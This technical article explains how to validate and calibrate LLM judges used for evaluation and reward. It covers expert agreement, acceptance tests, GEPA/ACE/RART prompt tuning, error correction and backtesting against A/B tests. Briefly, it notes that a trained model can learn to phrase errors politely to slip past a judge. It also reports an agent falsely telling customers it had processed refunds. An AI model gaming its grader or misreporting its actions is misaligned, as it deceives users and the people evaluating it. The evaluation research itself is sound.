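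Under the same model, an expert kappa of 0.69 means that each expert makes about 8 or 9 mistakes per 100 conversations. The judge makes about 13 if its 0.61 measures agreement with individual experts, or about 18, more than twice as many as an expert, if it measures agreement with the majority of three. Shopify calls the result near-human but doesn't specify which comparison it made.

#### Ambiguous conversations lower the ceiling

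Now suppose that experts never make mistakes, but 36% of conversations have no correct label, and for those each expert in effect tosses a coin. The experts agree on all of the clear conversations and half of the ambiguous ones, which again gives 82% agreement and a kappa of 0.64. This time Shopify is right, and no judge can do better, because nobody can predict a coin toss. Adding more experts doesn't help, since the majority of three coin tosses is as unpredictable as one.

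The same expert kappa of 0.64 can therefore mean a ceiling of 0.80 or 0.64 for the judge, depending on why the experts disagree. Two labels per conversation can't show the reason, but having more experts label some of the conversations can. If ten experts each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, most conversations will have at most two dissenters. If the disagreement comes from ambiguity, about two thirds will be unanimous and most of the rest will split close to evenly.

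Real disagreements usually fall between these extremes, with most experts favoring one label. If a share *m* of experts would give a conversation the more popular of two labels, two random experts agree on it with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. A judge that gives the popular label agrees with a random expert with probability *m*, which is never lower. For example, when 70% of experts would pass a conversation, two of them agree 58% of the time, while a judge that passes it agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. Agreement between experts is an upper limit on a judge's agreement with them only when the experts split evenly on every conversation that divides them.

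Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove a related result for tasks with a fixed set of labels in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The best possible judge, meaning one that is at least as close to the other annotators as any one annotator is, always gives the majority label.

#### Shared mistakes hide from every agreement measure

Experts may also make the same mistake. Suppose that in 10% of conversations the GraphQL agent's query leaves out refunded orders, the totals look plausible, and neither expert notices. If the experts agree on everything else, their kappa is 1. A judge that makes only the same mistake looks flawless, while a perfect judge agrees with the experts on only 90% of conversations and looks worse than either of them. Tuning the perfect judge towards the experts' labels would make it less accurate.

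More labels from the same kind of expert won't reveal this error, because the labels are all wrong in the same way. The team would have to compare the agent's answers with something other than expert opinion, such as figures calculated directly from the store's data.

#### Judges that beat human agreement

Several studies have found judges above the supposed ceiling. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replaced one of three human labels on each item with a judge's and measured whether the panel's agreement got worse. They tested 201 pairings of a model and a dataset, drawn from 18 models and 20 datasets. The judge was an acceptable replacement in 71 pairings. In 49 of those, the panel's agreement rose, so the judge must have agreed with the remaining people more than the person it replaced did.

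On one set of restaurant reviews, adding an LLM judge to a panel of two people raised the panel's alpha from 0.72 to 0.79 for most of the models tested. The judge is in two of the panel's three pairs, so its agreement with each person must have been roughly 0.83. The square-root rule gives a ceiling of 0.85 for that agreement.

In a smaller example, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to classify how chatbots respond when users challenge them. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.67 on 320 responses. A second expert labelled 100 of those responses, and the kappa between the two experts was only 0.58.

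The results by criterion are less reassuring. On whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim, the judge's kappa with the expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between experts. Alnasser and colleagues take the similar kappas as a sign that the distinction is hard for everyone. But the judge matched the experts on only 44.9% of the responses where both experts chose the same label, so many of its errors were on cases the experts found clear enough to agree on. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, the match rose to 85.2%. Two kappas can be nearly equal even when the judge and the experts struggle with different responses, so a team should also check the judge on the items where its experts agree.

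Han and colleagues ran the largest comparison of judges, with 54 models and 1,994 items, each labelled by three people. Models and people scored each answer as right, partly right or wrong against a reference answer. The average kappa between people was 0.801. Five judges exceeded it, but the best reached only 0.813, while the square-root rule gives a ceiling of about 0.89 for a perfect judge. Either none of the 54 was close to perfect or much of the human disagreement was about ambiguous answers, and the data don't show which.

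The researchers call four of these judges "super-consistent". They suggest that such judges may be more reliable than a single person, or may be overlooking subtleties over which people reasonably disagree. Agreement figures can't show which is true, because a judge that follows the majority gets the same score whether the dissenting expert was careless or had noticed something the others missed. The written reasons that Shopify and Netflix collect would be more useful, because someone can read the dissenter's explanation and decide whether the dissent was justified.

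### Rules for accepting a judge

Even if expert agreement doesn't set an upper limit on a judge's performance, a team still needs a rule for deciding when the judge is good enough. Most published rules test whether the judge could pass for one of the human raters, but they require different amounts of evidence.

Shopify's 2025 version is the most informal. For each conversation in its ground truth set, the team randomly substitutes the judge for one of the human raters. The team trusts the judge once it is difficult to tell which groups of raters include it. However, the test is easier to pass with less data. With 25 conversations, a judge with a kappa of 0.4 could easily be mistaken for an expert with a kappa of 0.69, because both estimates are noisy.

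Han and colleagues turn the same idea into a number. They first reject any judge whose correlation with the average human score is below 0.80, which left 36 of the 54. They then put the judge in a group with the three human raters and compute:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \text{mean}(\kappa_{\text{humans}})}{\text{sd}(\kappa_{\text{humans}})}$$

A judge with a *z* between −1 and 1 counts as human-like. Twenty-three judges qualified, and four super-consistent judges brought the top tier to 27. The human-like judges had kappas between 0.753 and 0.806, a range so narrow that the rule needs a very large sample. With only 25 conversations, noise would determine whether a judge qualified. The standard deviation also comes from just three pairs of people, so replacing one rater could move the boundary noticeably.

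Netflix's rule sets only a lower limit. At least three people label every explanation in a regular sample of about 300, and their majority label serves as the truth. Kong and colleagues then score the judge and each rater against that majority, and require:

$$M(J) \geq \text{mean}(M(H)) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(H))$$

*M* can be any of Netflix's measures, such as specificity. *M(J)* is the judge's result, and *M(H)* is the set of individual raters' results. The judge may therefore score up to two standard deviations below the average rater.

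This limit falls when raters disagree more, as they may on an unusually difficult sample. If three raters have specificities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, the judge needs at least 0.89. If they have 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, it needs only 0.65. Netflix intends this so that a judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. But raters can also disagree because one of them is careless or the guidelines are unclear, and in the second example a judge that misses 35% of the bad explanations would still pass. A fixed minimum alongside the band would prevent that, but it would also cause some false alarms in weeks when the sample is difficult.

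The raters also have a small advantage over the judge, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. In the earlier model, where experts are right 90% of the time, an expert in a group of three agrees with the group's majority 91% of the time, compared with about 88% for an equally accurate judge from outside the group.

#### The alternative annotator test

The test that Calderon and colleagues propose removes this advantage by leaving each person out in turn. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

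1. Set one annotator aside. On every item, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining annotators and how well the absent annotator does.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the annotator's share exceeds the judge's by less than an allowed margin, at the usual level of statistical significance. If so, the judge beats that annotator.
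4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose experts A and B pass a conversation, C fails it, and the judge passes it. With C set aside, the judge agrees with both A and B, while C agrees with neither, so the judge beats C. With A set aside, the judge and A both agree with B and disagree with C, so they tie. With three experts, the judge has to beat at least two of them overall.

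Unlike Shopify's swap, this test puts the burden of proof on the judge, so a judge tested on too small a sample will fail. But the result also depends on the margin, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing experts saves more money. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the experts. That may be acceptable for labelling a dataset, but saving money on labels doesn't justify a worse reward. A team that plans to train on the scores should choose a smaller margin, which requires more items. In the researchers' experiments, halving the margin from 0.2 to 0.1 typically doubled the number needed.

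On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. No model passed on the tenth, in which experts compared two chatbots' conversations. That dataset is probably the closest of the ten to judging an assistant like Sidekick. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, so current ones might do better.

Omar and colleagues extend the test to cases where different people label different items, as often happens when a large team shares the work. Their procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items and picks three human labels for each. It computes the panel's alpha, replaces one of the three labels with the judge's, and computes alpha again. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10% in at least 95% of these draws. For example, a panel with an alpha of 0.70 has a disagreement of 0.30, so its alpha may fall by up to 0.03. Like Netflix's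 band, this margin widens as people disagree more. Judges that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so the researchers recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, also had known correct labels, so the method could be checked directly. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

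Of the 201 pairings, 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. The dataset mattered more than the model: every judge passed on the restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. A company therefore can't rely on a model's results on other tasks and has to test the judge on its own. About 100 items were usually enough for this test, four times as many as Shopify's 25. Passing shows only that the judge can stand in for a person on outputs like those in the sample, not that its scores will train a better model.

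### Conversations with more than one defensible label

All these rules assume each expert gives one label per item, but sometimes an expert thinks two labels are reasonable and has to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they compare the usual forced choice with a "response set", in which raters mark every label they consider reasonable.

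An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes how forced choices lose information:

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the share of raters who, after careful thought, would endorse each possible set of labels. *E* adds the mistakes raters make when reporting those sets, *F* describes how they choose a single label from a set, and *O* is the mix of labels the team sees.

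Suppose 20% of experts think a conversation clearly passes, 20% think it clearly fails, and 60% consider both labels reasonable. If nobody makes a mistake and the experts who accept both labels choose "fail" three times out of four, 65% of the labels will be "fail". The majority label is "fail", although 80% of the experts would have accepted a pass.

This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Imagine that 30% of conversations are open to both labels and that experts, being cautious, always fail them. One judge agrees with the experts about which conversations are open and how to label the rest, but it passes the open ones. It matches the experts' forced choices 70% of the time. A second judge fails the open ones but gets a fifth of the clear conversations wrong. It matches 86% of the time, so the team would pick it, even though only the second judge makes real mistakes.

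Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

Response sets take experts longer, and Shopify must still decide whether doubtful conversations should fail. If they should, that rule should be in the anchors, and a judge that passes those conversations is wrong. If Shopify has no preference, a judge shouldn't lose marks for either label. Letting experts mark both scores on the original 25 conversations would show how much of their disagreement comes from ambiguity and how much from mistakes, and so whether the judge's ceiling is closer to their kappa or to its square root.

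## Tuning the judge to match expert labels

A judge prompted with only the rubric can apply the anchors very differently from the experts, so Shopify calibrates it before trusting it. Shopify's 2025 judges began with a kappa near zero, and prompt changes brought them close to the experts. To calibrate a judge without changing its weights, someone runs it on labelled conversations, checks where it disagrees with the experts, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Shopify automates this process with DSPy, a library for building programs out of prompts, and two methods called GEPA and ACE.

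A careful team splits the labelled conversations into training, validation and test sets. It uses the training set to find what the judge gets wrong, the validation set to choose which version of the prompt to keep, and the test set to measure the final version. The test set has to be separate because conversations that have already influenced the prompt can't give a fair measure of it.

### GEPA and ACE

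Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method for improving the prompts of any system built on language models. (The name is short for Genetic-Pareto.) When the system is a judge, its task is to score a conversation, and it succeeds if its score matches the expert's. The method then works like this:

1. Score the first prompt on the validation examples and put it in a pool of candidates.
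2. Pick a candidate from the pool and run it on a few training examples, saving the judge's reasoning along with its verdicts.
3. Show a second language model the prompt, the saved reasoning, the scores and any written feedback. This model works out what in the prompt led to the mistakes and writes a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same few examples. If it does better, add it to the pool and score it on all the validation examples.
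5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the candidate with the best average validation score.

Step 3 uses the experts' written reasons, since Agrawal and colleagues mention graders' explanations as a possible source of feedback. For example, if an expert writes that the answer covered the wrong month, the second model can add a rule about dates.

The "Pareto" part of GEPA is how it chooses a candidate in step 2. Suppose there are ten validation conversations. Prompt A gets 1–7 right, prompt B gets 1–3 and 8–10 right, and prompt C gets 1–5 right. GEPA drops C because A gets all of C's conversations right and two more. It keeps B, despite its lower total, because B gets three conversations right that A gets wrong. It then picks between A and B at random, in proportion to the number of conversations on which each has the best score, so it picks A with probability 7/13 and B with probability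 6/13. A method that always refined the prompt with the highest total would never return to B, and might never produce a prompt that gets conversations 8–10 right.

In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with a small model on four tasks, this way of choosing raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always refining the best prompt. None of the tasks involved judging, so the size of the gain may not carry over. GEPA also needed few examples to learn from, which matters for a judge because labelling each conversation takes an expert's time. It reached its best results after 79 to 737 runs on training examples, although checking candidates on the validation set took many more runs.

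ACE, the method in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), maintains a "playbook" and never rewrites the whole prompt. The playbook is a list of short entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the model. One model attempts the task, a second compares the attempts with the results and extracts lessons, and a third turns the lessons into new or revised entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes duplicates. A judge's playbook might include the rule that a correct total for the wrong month is a fault in execution, not completeness.

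Such small edits are meant to prevent a failure that the researchers call context collapse. In one of their tests, a model rewrote all its accumulated notes at every step. At one point the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the model was 66.7% accurate. At the next step it condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes.

Agrawal and colleagues count GEPA's short prompts as an advantage, but Zhang and colleagues, who developed ACE, argue that short prompts leave out details a model needs. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, ACE beat GEPA by 59.4% to 46.4% on a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Neither group compared the methods on judging, and Shopify hasn't published separate results for each, so a team would have to try both.

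Neither method makes up for bad labels. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE on a task of tagging financial terms, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE had the correct answers to learn from, but fell to 67.3% without them. A team with doubtful expert labels should fix them before using either method.

### Netflix's Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning

A judge can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. An expert might fail an explanation because it misdescribes a film's plot, while the judge fails it for its tone. A method that looks only at labels counts this as a success. Kong and colleagues at Netflix designed Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning (RART) to catch such cases. It tunes each of Netflix's three judges separately and changes only the rubric, leaving the rest of the prompt fixed:

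1. **Score.** The judge labels the training and validation examples and gives a reason for each label.
2. **Compare with earlier versions.** If the current rubric has the best validation score so far, the system saves it. If it is good enough on every metric, tuning stops.
3. **Collect wrong labels.** These are the examples on which the judge and the human disagree.
4. **Collect right verdicts with wrong reasons.** For examples that both the judge and the human failed, a second model, the meta-judge, decides whether their reasons match.
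5. **Rewrite.** A third model revises the rubric to fix both kinds of error, and the process starts again.

When the loop ends, Netflix uses the saved rubric, which may not be the last one.

The validation score combines three metrics. Two are specificity and recall (also called sensitivity), the shares of bad explanations rejected and of good ones passed. The third, reasoning agreement, is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects for the same reason as the human. Netflix weights them 3:1:1:

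$$s = 3 \times \text{specificity} + \text{recall} + \text{reasoning agreement}$$

Here is an invented example with 50 bad and 50 good explanations:

| | Strict rubric | Lenient rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Bad explanations rejected | 45 (0.90) | 42 (0.84) |
| Good explanations passed | 40 (0.80) | 46 (0.92) |
| Bad explanations rejected for the right reason | 35 (0.70) | 36 (0.72) |
| Labels matched, out of 100 | 85 | 88 |
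| Score *s* | 4.20 | 4.16 |

RART would keep the strict rubric even though it matches fewer labels. It actually favors strictness by more than 3:1, because a judge that lets a bad explanation through also fails to give the right reason for rejecting it. This preference suits a filter like Netflix's, where letting a bad explanation through is the worse error.

Kong and colleagues tested whether the reasons helped by comparing RART with an otherwise identical loop that used only wrong labels. They ran both on eight random splits of their benchmark of about 900 explanations. The results differed by criterion:

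- On the first, RART improved specificity more than label-only tuning did, but recall suffered.
- On the second, the original rubric was already close to the best possible score, and the two methods did about equally well.
- On the third, label-only tuning made specificity and reasoning agreement collapse every time it rewrote the rubric, so the system fell back on roughly the original version. RART improved both metrics and slightly raised recall.

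The reasons helped on two of the three criteria, but with a drawback on one of those two. The eight splits reuse the same explanations, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate datasets would be. Netflix hasn't compared RART with GEPA. Kong and colleagues describe RART as a simpler, greedy relative of GEPA and suggest a Pareto pool as a future improvement.

All of this depends on the meta-judge, which agreed with trained raters 98.6% of the time on 300 pairs of reasons. That agreement is high, but Kong and colleagues don't report how many of the pairs matched. If 95% did, a model that always answered "match" would score 95%. They also point out that comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation, and that the judge and meta-judge belong to the same model family and may make the same mistakes.

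In a loop like Shopify's, GRPO uses only the judge's score, not its reason. The reasons are still worth checking during calibration, because a judge that rejects bad answers for their curt tone will stop rejecting them once the model learns to write the same errors in a polite tone.

### Results at DoorDash and Shopify

Herrera, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Build, Judge, Optimize*, describe a judge for a grocery-shopping assistant at the delivery company DoorDash. It applies pass/fail checks in four areas, and tuning it with GEPA raised its agreement with human reviewers from 84.1% to 91.4%. But the paper's own table gives overall figures of 88.47% and 93.45%:

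| Area | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping execution | 50% | 90.4% | 95.0% |
| Personalisation and context | 20% | 70.8% | 80.2% |
| Conversational quality | 10% | 91.1% | 99.0% |
| Safety and compliance | 20% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Overall (weighted) | 100% | 88.47% | 93.45% |

Both pairs of figures fit the data. The headline figures are the plain averages of the first three areas, leaving out safety, while the table's totals use all four areas and their weights. The gain is therefore either 7.3 or 5.0 percentage points. (The paper's column of improvements adds to the confusion, because its figures for the separate areas appear to be relative changes. It lists 13.2 for personalisation, where agreement rose by 9.4 points.)

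The perfect score for safety may not mean much, because a judge that passed everything would get the same score if the reviewers saw no safety violations. Herrera and colleagues don't say how many conversations they used or whether they measured the improvement on conversations not used for tuning.

The shopping judge's prompt is published in both its original and tuned versions. The original had a few lines for each check, such as whether key items were missing or incorrect. The tuned version counts an item as in the cart only if the record shows that the assistant selected it, so appearing in search results isn't enough. It also says that a user's later clarifications override earlier requests. These rules would help on almost any order. Others seem to come from particular mistakes, such as the rules that pre-inflated balloons must be described as "inflated" and that a cart for tacos needs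 the core ingredients but not every topping.

Toloka, which labels conversations for Shopify, reports a larger gain. Sidekick's customer-segmentation skill turns requests such as "customers who spent $500 or more last month" into queries. Changes to the prompt alone raised the "average class accuracy" of the judge for this skill from 75% to 89% in a month. Toloka doesn't define the measure, but it usually means the accuracy on each label, averaged so that a common label doesn't dominate. If there were two labels, pass and fail, the judge's errors fell by more than half.

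Toloka sells this service, and it gives neither the number of conversations nor details of any held-out test. It argues that the gain is real because its experts labelled the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. Blind labelling stops the experts from drifting towards the judge, but someone could still fit the judge's prompt too closely to their labels. The separate check on the labels by Shopify's own team is more reassuring. The team reviews a sample every week and traces each disagreement to a mistake, an ambiguous guideline or a new kind of case.

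### When a tuned prompt fits only the examples it came from

Overfitting, in this setting, means that a prompt improves on the conversations used to tune it but not on new ones. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, give a clear example. Their judges scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text conveyed a set of facts. The researchers labelled 540 texts and improved the judge's prompt by repeatedly running it with one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. After fixing the prompt, they labelled another 108 texts and tried it with several models. The table gives the weighted kappa with the human labels:

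| Judge | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

The other judges did about as well on the held-out texts as before, so DeepSeek's drop can't simply be due to harder texts. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible because DeepSeek's mistakes had guided the changes. With only 108 texts and one label each, chance could explain some of the drop, but the drop is large. The problem also affected the answer to the study's main question, whether models are less faithful to facts they don't believe. DeepSeek's scores showed an effect three to four times as large as Kimi's.

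Choosing among many prompts causes a similar problem, even if nobody tailors a prompt to particular conversations. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 85%, on 100 validation conversations. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 91% by luck. Real prompts tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. GEPA and RART both choose the prompt with the best validation score, so that score is too high to report as the judge's accuracy.

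Judges are also inconsistent from one run to the next. When Kochelka and colleagues ran the same prompt twice on the 540 texts, 11.1% of DeepSeek's scores and 8.9% of Kimi's changed, and each judge's kappa moved by about 0.02. An improvement of 0.02 after a prompt change could therefore be noise.

The remedy is a test set that nobody looks at until the prompt is final. Shopify's 25 double-labelled conversations are too few to split into training, validation and test sets, so calibration needs a much larger labelled sample. Shopify hasn't said how large its calibration sample is.

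### What a reference answer adds

A judge makes some mistakes because it can't answer the question correctly itself, and a clearer rubric won't fix those. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Several of those models then acted as judges, with and without a reference answer.

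The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when it had to pick the correct response from a pair:

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o judged responses well when it could answer the question itself and poorly when it couldn't. Giving it its own answer as a reference made its judgments worse on the questions it got wrong, presumably because it marked responses against its own error. With an expert's answer as the reference, it judged the questions it couldn't answer almost as well as the others. The pattern was stronger when GPT-4o marked one response at a time, which is how a judge usually supplies a reward. In that setting, kappa on the questions it couldn't answer rose from 0.16 without a reference to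 0.81 with an expert's.

The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 when given expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Model-written references need checking because they are often flawed. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the existing benchmark, 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

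Current models can answer many more questions than these older judges, but even a far better model can't determine on its own how much stock a particular merchant has. For live requests to Shopify's agent, which come without references, the nearest substitute is evidence from the store, such as the query and the data it returned. DoorDash's judge similarly checks the record of actions and the final cart. This evidence shows whether an answer matches the data, but not whether the query fetched the right data.

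A team that gives its judge references during calibration should also check that the judge will have them in production. If it won't, the calibration results will overstate how well the judge performs there.

### Correcting an average

Even a well-tuned judge makes mistakes that distort the measured pass rate. A team that knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the pass rate without changing the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

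The responses that a judge passes are a mixture of good ones it rightly passes and bad ones it wrongly passes:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of conversations, the true pass rate is 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. In a set of 1,000 conversations, about 769 would then be good. The judge would pass about 731 of those and 69 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 800.

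This judge's reported rate is too high when fewer than about 86% of responses are good, and too low when more than that are. Changes in the true rate are also understated, because they are multiplied by the formula's denominator, 0.65. If the true rate rises by 10 points, the reported rate rises by only 6.5.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. With expert labels for 100 good and 100 bad conversations, the estimate of the true rate in the example has a margin of error of about 6 points, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of others. With only 25 labelled conversations, about 19 of them good, the margin is roughly 17 points, which makes the correction almost useless.

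The error rates also have to apply to the model that the team is measuring. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the mix of good and bad responses changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this condition can fail badly. He had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with one model's error rates could even produce a confident but wrong ranking. A loop that retrains its model every day has the same problem, because its error rates were measured on the previous day's model.

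### Why the formula can't repair a reward

The correction estimates how many of the judge's passes are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones. It can therefore correct an average, but not the reward for a particular response.

A developer could still apply the formula to each score. With the same judge, a pass would become (1 − 0.30)/0.65, or 1.08, and a fail would become −0.30/0.65, or −0.46. These rewards would be correct on average, at 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones. But every pass would still get the same reward, whether or not the judge was right.

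The correction doesn't affect training in GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it only shifts and rescales the scores, and GRPO cancels both changes. If the judge passes two responses out of four, the four advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 with or without the correction. If one of the passes was a mistake, training reinforces that response as strongly as the other.

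Cai and colleagues avoid this by changing the update after that step. One of their methods needs only the rate at which the judge rejects good responses, here 5%. A pass counts as +0.05 and a fail as −0.95, so good responses average zero and training makes bad ones less likely. This method improved training on mathematics problems. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding from a related correction.

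GRPO can tolerate many judge errors if they are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that training moves towards correct responses as long as the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is above zero. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors still weaken the learning signal and leave the model worse than accurate rewards would. In their analysis, the signal's strength is this denominator divided by the standard deviation of the judge's scores.

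By this measure, Netflix's weights may not suit a judge that supplies rewards. In the earlier example, the denominator is 0.70 for the strict rubric and 0.76 for the lenient one. When half of the model's responses are good, the lenient rubric gives the stronger signal, although RART would reject it. The strict rubric is better only when fewer than about 20% of responses are good. A team should therefore reconsider the tuning weights before using a filter as a reward.

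All these results treat the judge's errors as random, but a judge that overlooks a missing refund once will probably do so every time. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on a response's content, in which case their correction leaves some bias. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. A judge with a large denominator, measured over all conversations, can therefore still make the model worse on those that involve refunds if it scores wrong answers above right ones there.

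## Testing the judge against past A/B experiments

Calibration makes a judge agree with experts, but the experts can be wrong about what helps users. Shopify next compares the judge's verdicts with what users did in past A/B tests. These tests randomly assign users to the current version of a product (the control) or a changed one (the variant), so a difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the change.

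In an A/B test, the company compares groups of users on an online metric, which measures what live users do. Shopify mentions engagement and retention (whether users keep coming back). Fin, which makes a customer-support agent of the same name, relies mainly on the resolution rate, the share of conversations the agent handles without a human. An A/B test can take weeks, but Fin's judges can grade a few thousand conversations in under an hour, before any customer sees the new version. This speed is useful only if the judge's scores move in the same direction as the metric.

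### Running the backtest

Shopify gives only a brief instruction for this check. The result means more if the team follows a fixed procedure, such as this one:

1. **Choose the tests.** Before tuning the judge, set a rule for which tests count, such as every test of the agent in the past two years with at least 20,000 users. Name one metric for each.
2. **Set them aside.** Keep conversations from these tests out of the calibration data.
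3. **Freeze the judge.** Fix its rubric, its prompt and the model behind it.
4. **Score both versions.** Take a random sample of stored conversations from each group, remove anything that reveals the version, and have the judge score them.
5. **Compare.** Subtract the control's average score from the variant's. Check whether the sign matches the A/B result, and then whether bigger changes in score go with bigger changes in the metric.

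The first three steps stop a team from tuning the judge until it passes. A judge that picks at random has about a 2% chance of getting at least 10 of 12 tests right, but a team that tries ten such judges has an 18% chance of finding at least one that scores that well. As in calibration, a team can't measure the judge with tests that have influenced it, so it helps to keep some in reserve.

Step 4 can make the judge look more accurate than it is if, by chance, the users who got the variant asked easier questions. The judge's scores and the users' satisfaction would both be higher in that group, so the judge would seem to have predicted an improvement that never happened. To avoid this, the team can calculate the metric using only users whose conversations the judge didn't score. Scoring requires only a few thousand conversations, so a large test loses little data.

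Engineers at Fin use "backtest" to mean replaying a few thousand old conversations through both the current system and a proposed one, then comparing the two answers to each request. They are testing the proposed system and assume that the judges are right, whereas Shopify's backtest tests the judge and generates no new answers.

Fin's experience shows why the judge needs its own test. In 2024, a judge's scores showed a sharp rise in made-up claims after engineers gave the agent the whole conversation instead of a summary. The agent had started telling customers that it had processed their refunds, which it couldn't do, so Fin blocked the release. But when people later labelled a sample, they found that other judges, which scored how well the agent followed a customer's instructions, were too harsh. Without this check, Fin would have kept blocking good changes.

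### How many right answers are enough

Suppose 12 past tests had a clear winner and the judge picks 10 of them. If it were guessing, each answer would have a 50% chance of being right, and the probability of doing at least this well would be:

$$P(\text{10 or more of 12}) = \frac{66 + 12 + 1}{2^{12}} = \frac{79}{4096} \approx 0.02$$

A judge that guessed would get at least 10 of 12 tests right about 2% of the time (of 4,096 possible outcomes, 66 have exactly 10 right, 12 have 11, and one has all 12). Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation for a score of 10, but the 95% interval for the judge's true accuracy still runs from about 52% to 98%. A team needs around 40 tests to reliably tell a judge that is right 70% of the time from one that guesses.

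Random guessing may also be too easy a baseline to beat. If the new variant won 10 of the 12 tests, a judge that always picks the variant gets 10 right without any skill. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) studied a catalogue of web-page tests in which the variant had won 76% of the time. At that win rate, always picking the variant has a 42% chance of getting at least 10 of 12 right. In one group of 33 tests on which the repeated votes of the paper's judge were unanimous, the judge was right 76% of the time, but always picking the variant would have been right 94% of the time.

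A company's full record usually has the opposite imbalance. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, only about 12% of its A/B tests end in a shipped positive result, so a judge that always predicts "no win" is right 88% of the time. In the invented example below, a more useful judge has a lower accuracy:

| Result of 100 past tests | Judge predicts a win | Judge predicts no win |
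|---|---|---|
| 12 wins | 9 | 3 |
| 88 others | 18 | 70 |

This judge is right on only 79 tests, but a third of the changes it favours are wins, compared with 12% of all changes. The team would have found nine of the 12 wins by testing only the 27 changes it favours.

A team should therefore report the judge's accuracy on wins and losses separately. A judge that gets five of six wins and five of six losses right is much more convincing than one that gets ten of ten wins but neither of two losses, although both score 10 out of 12. Tests with no clear winner are also worth including, because a judge that reports large gains for changes that made no difference would mislead anyone choosing between versions.

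#### Small tests often name the wrong winner

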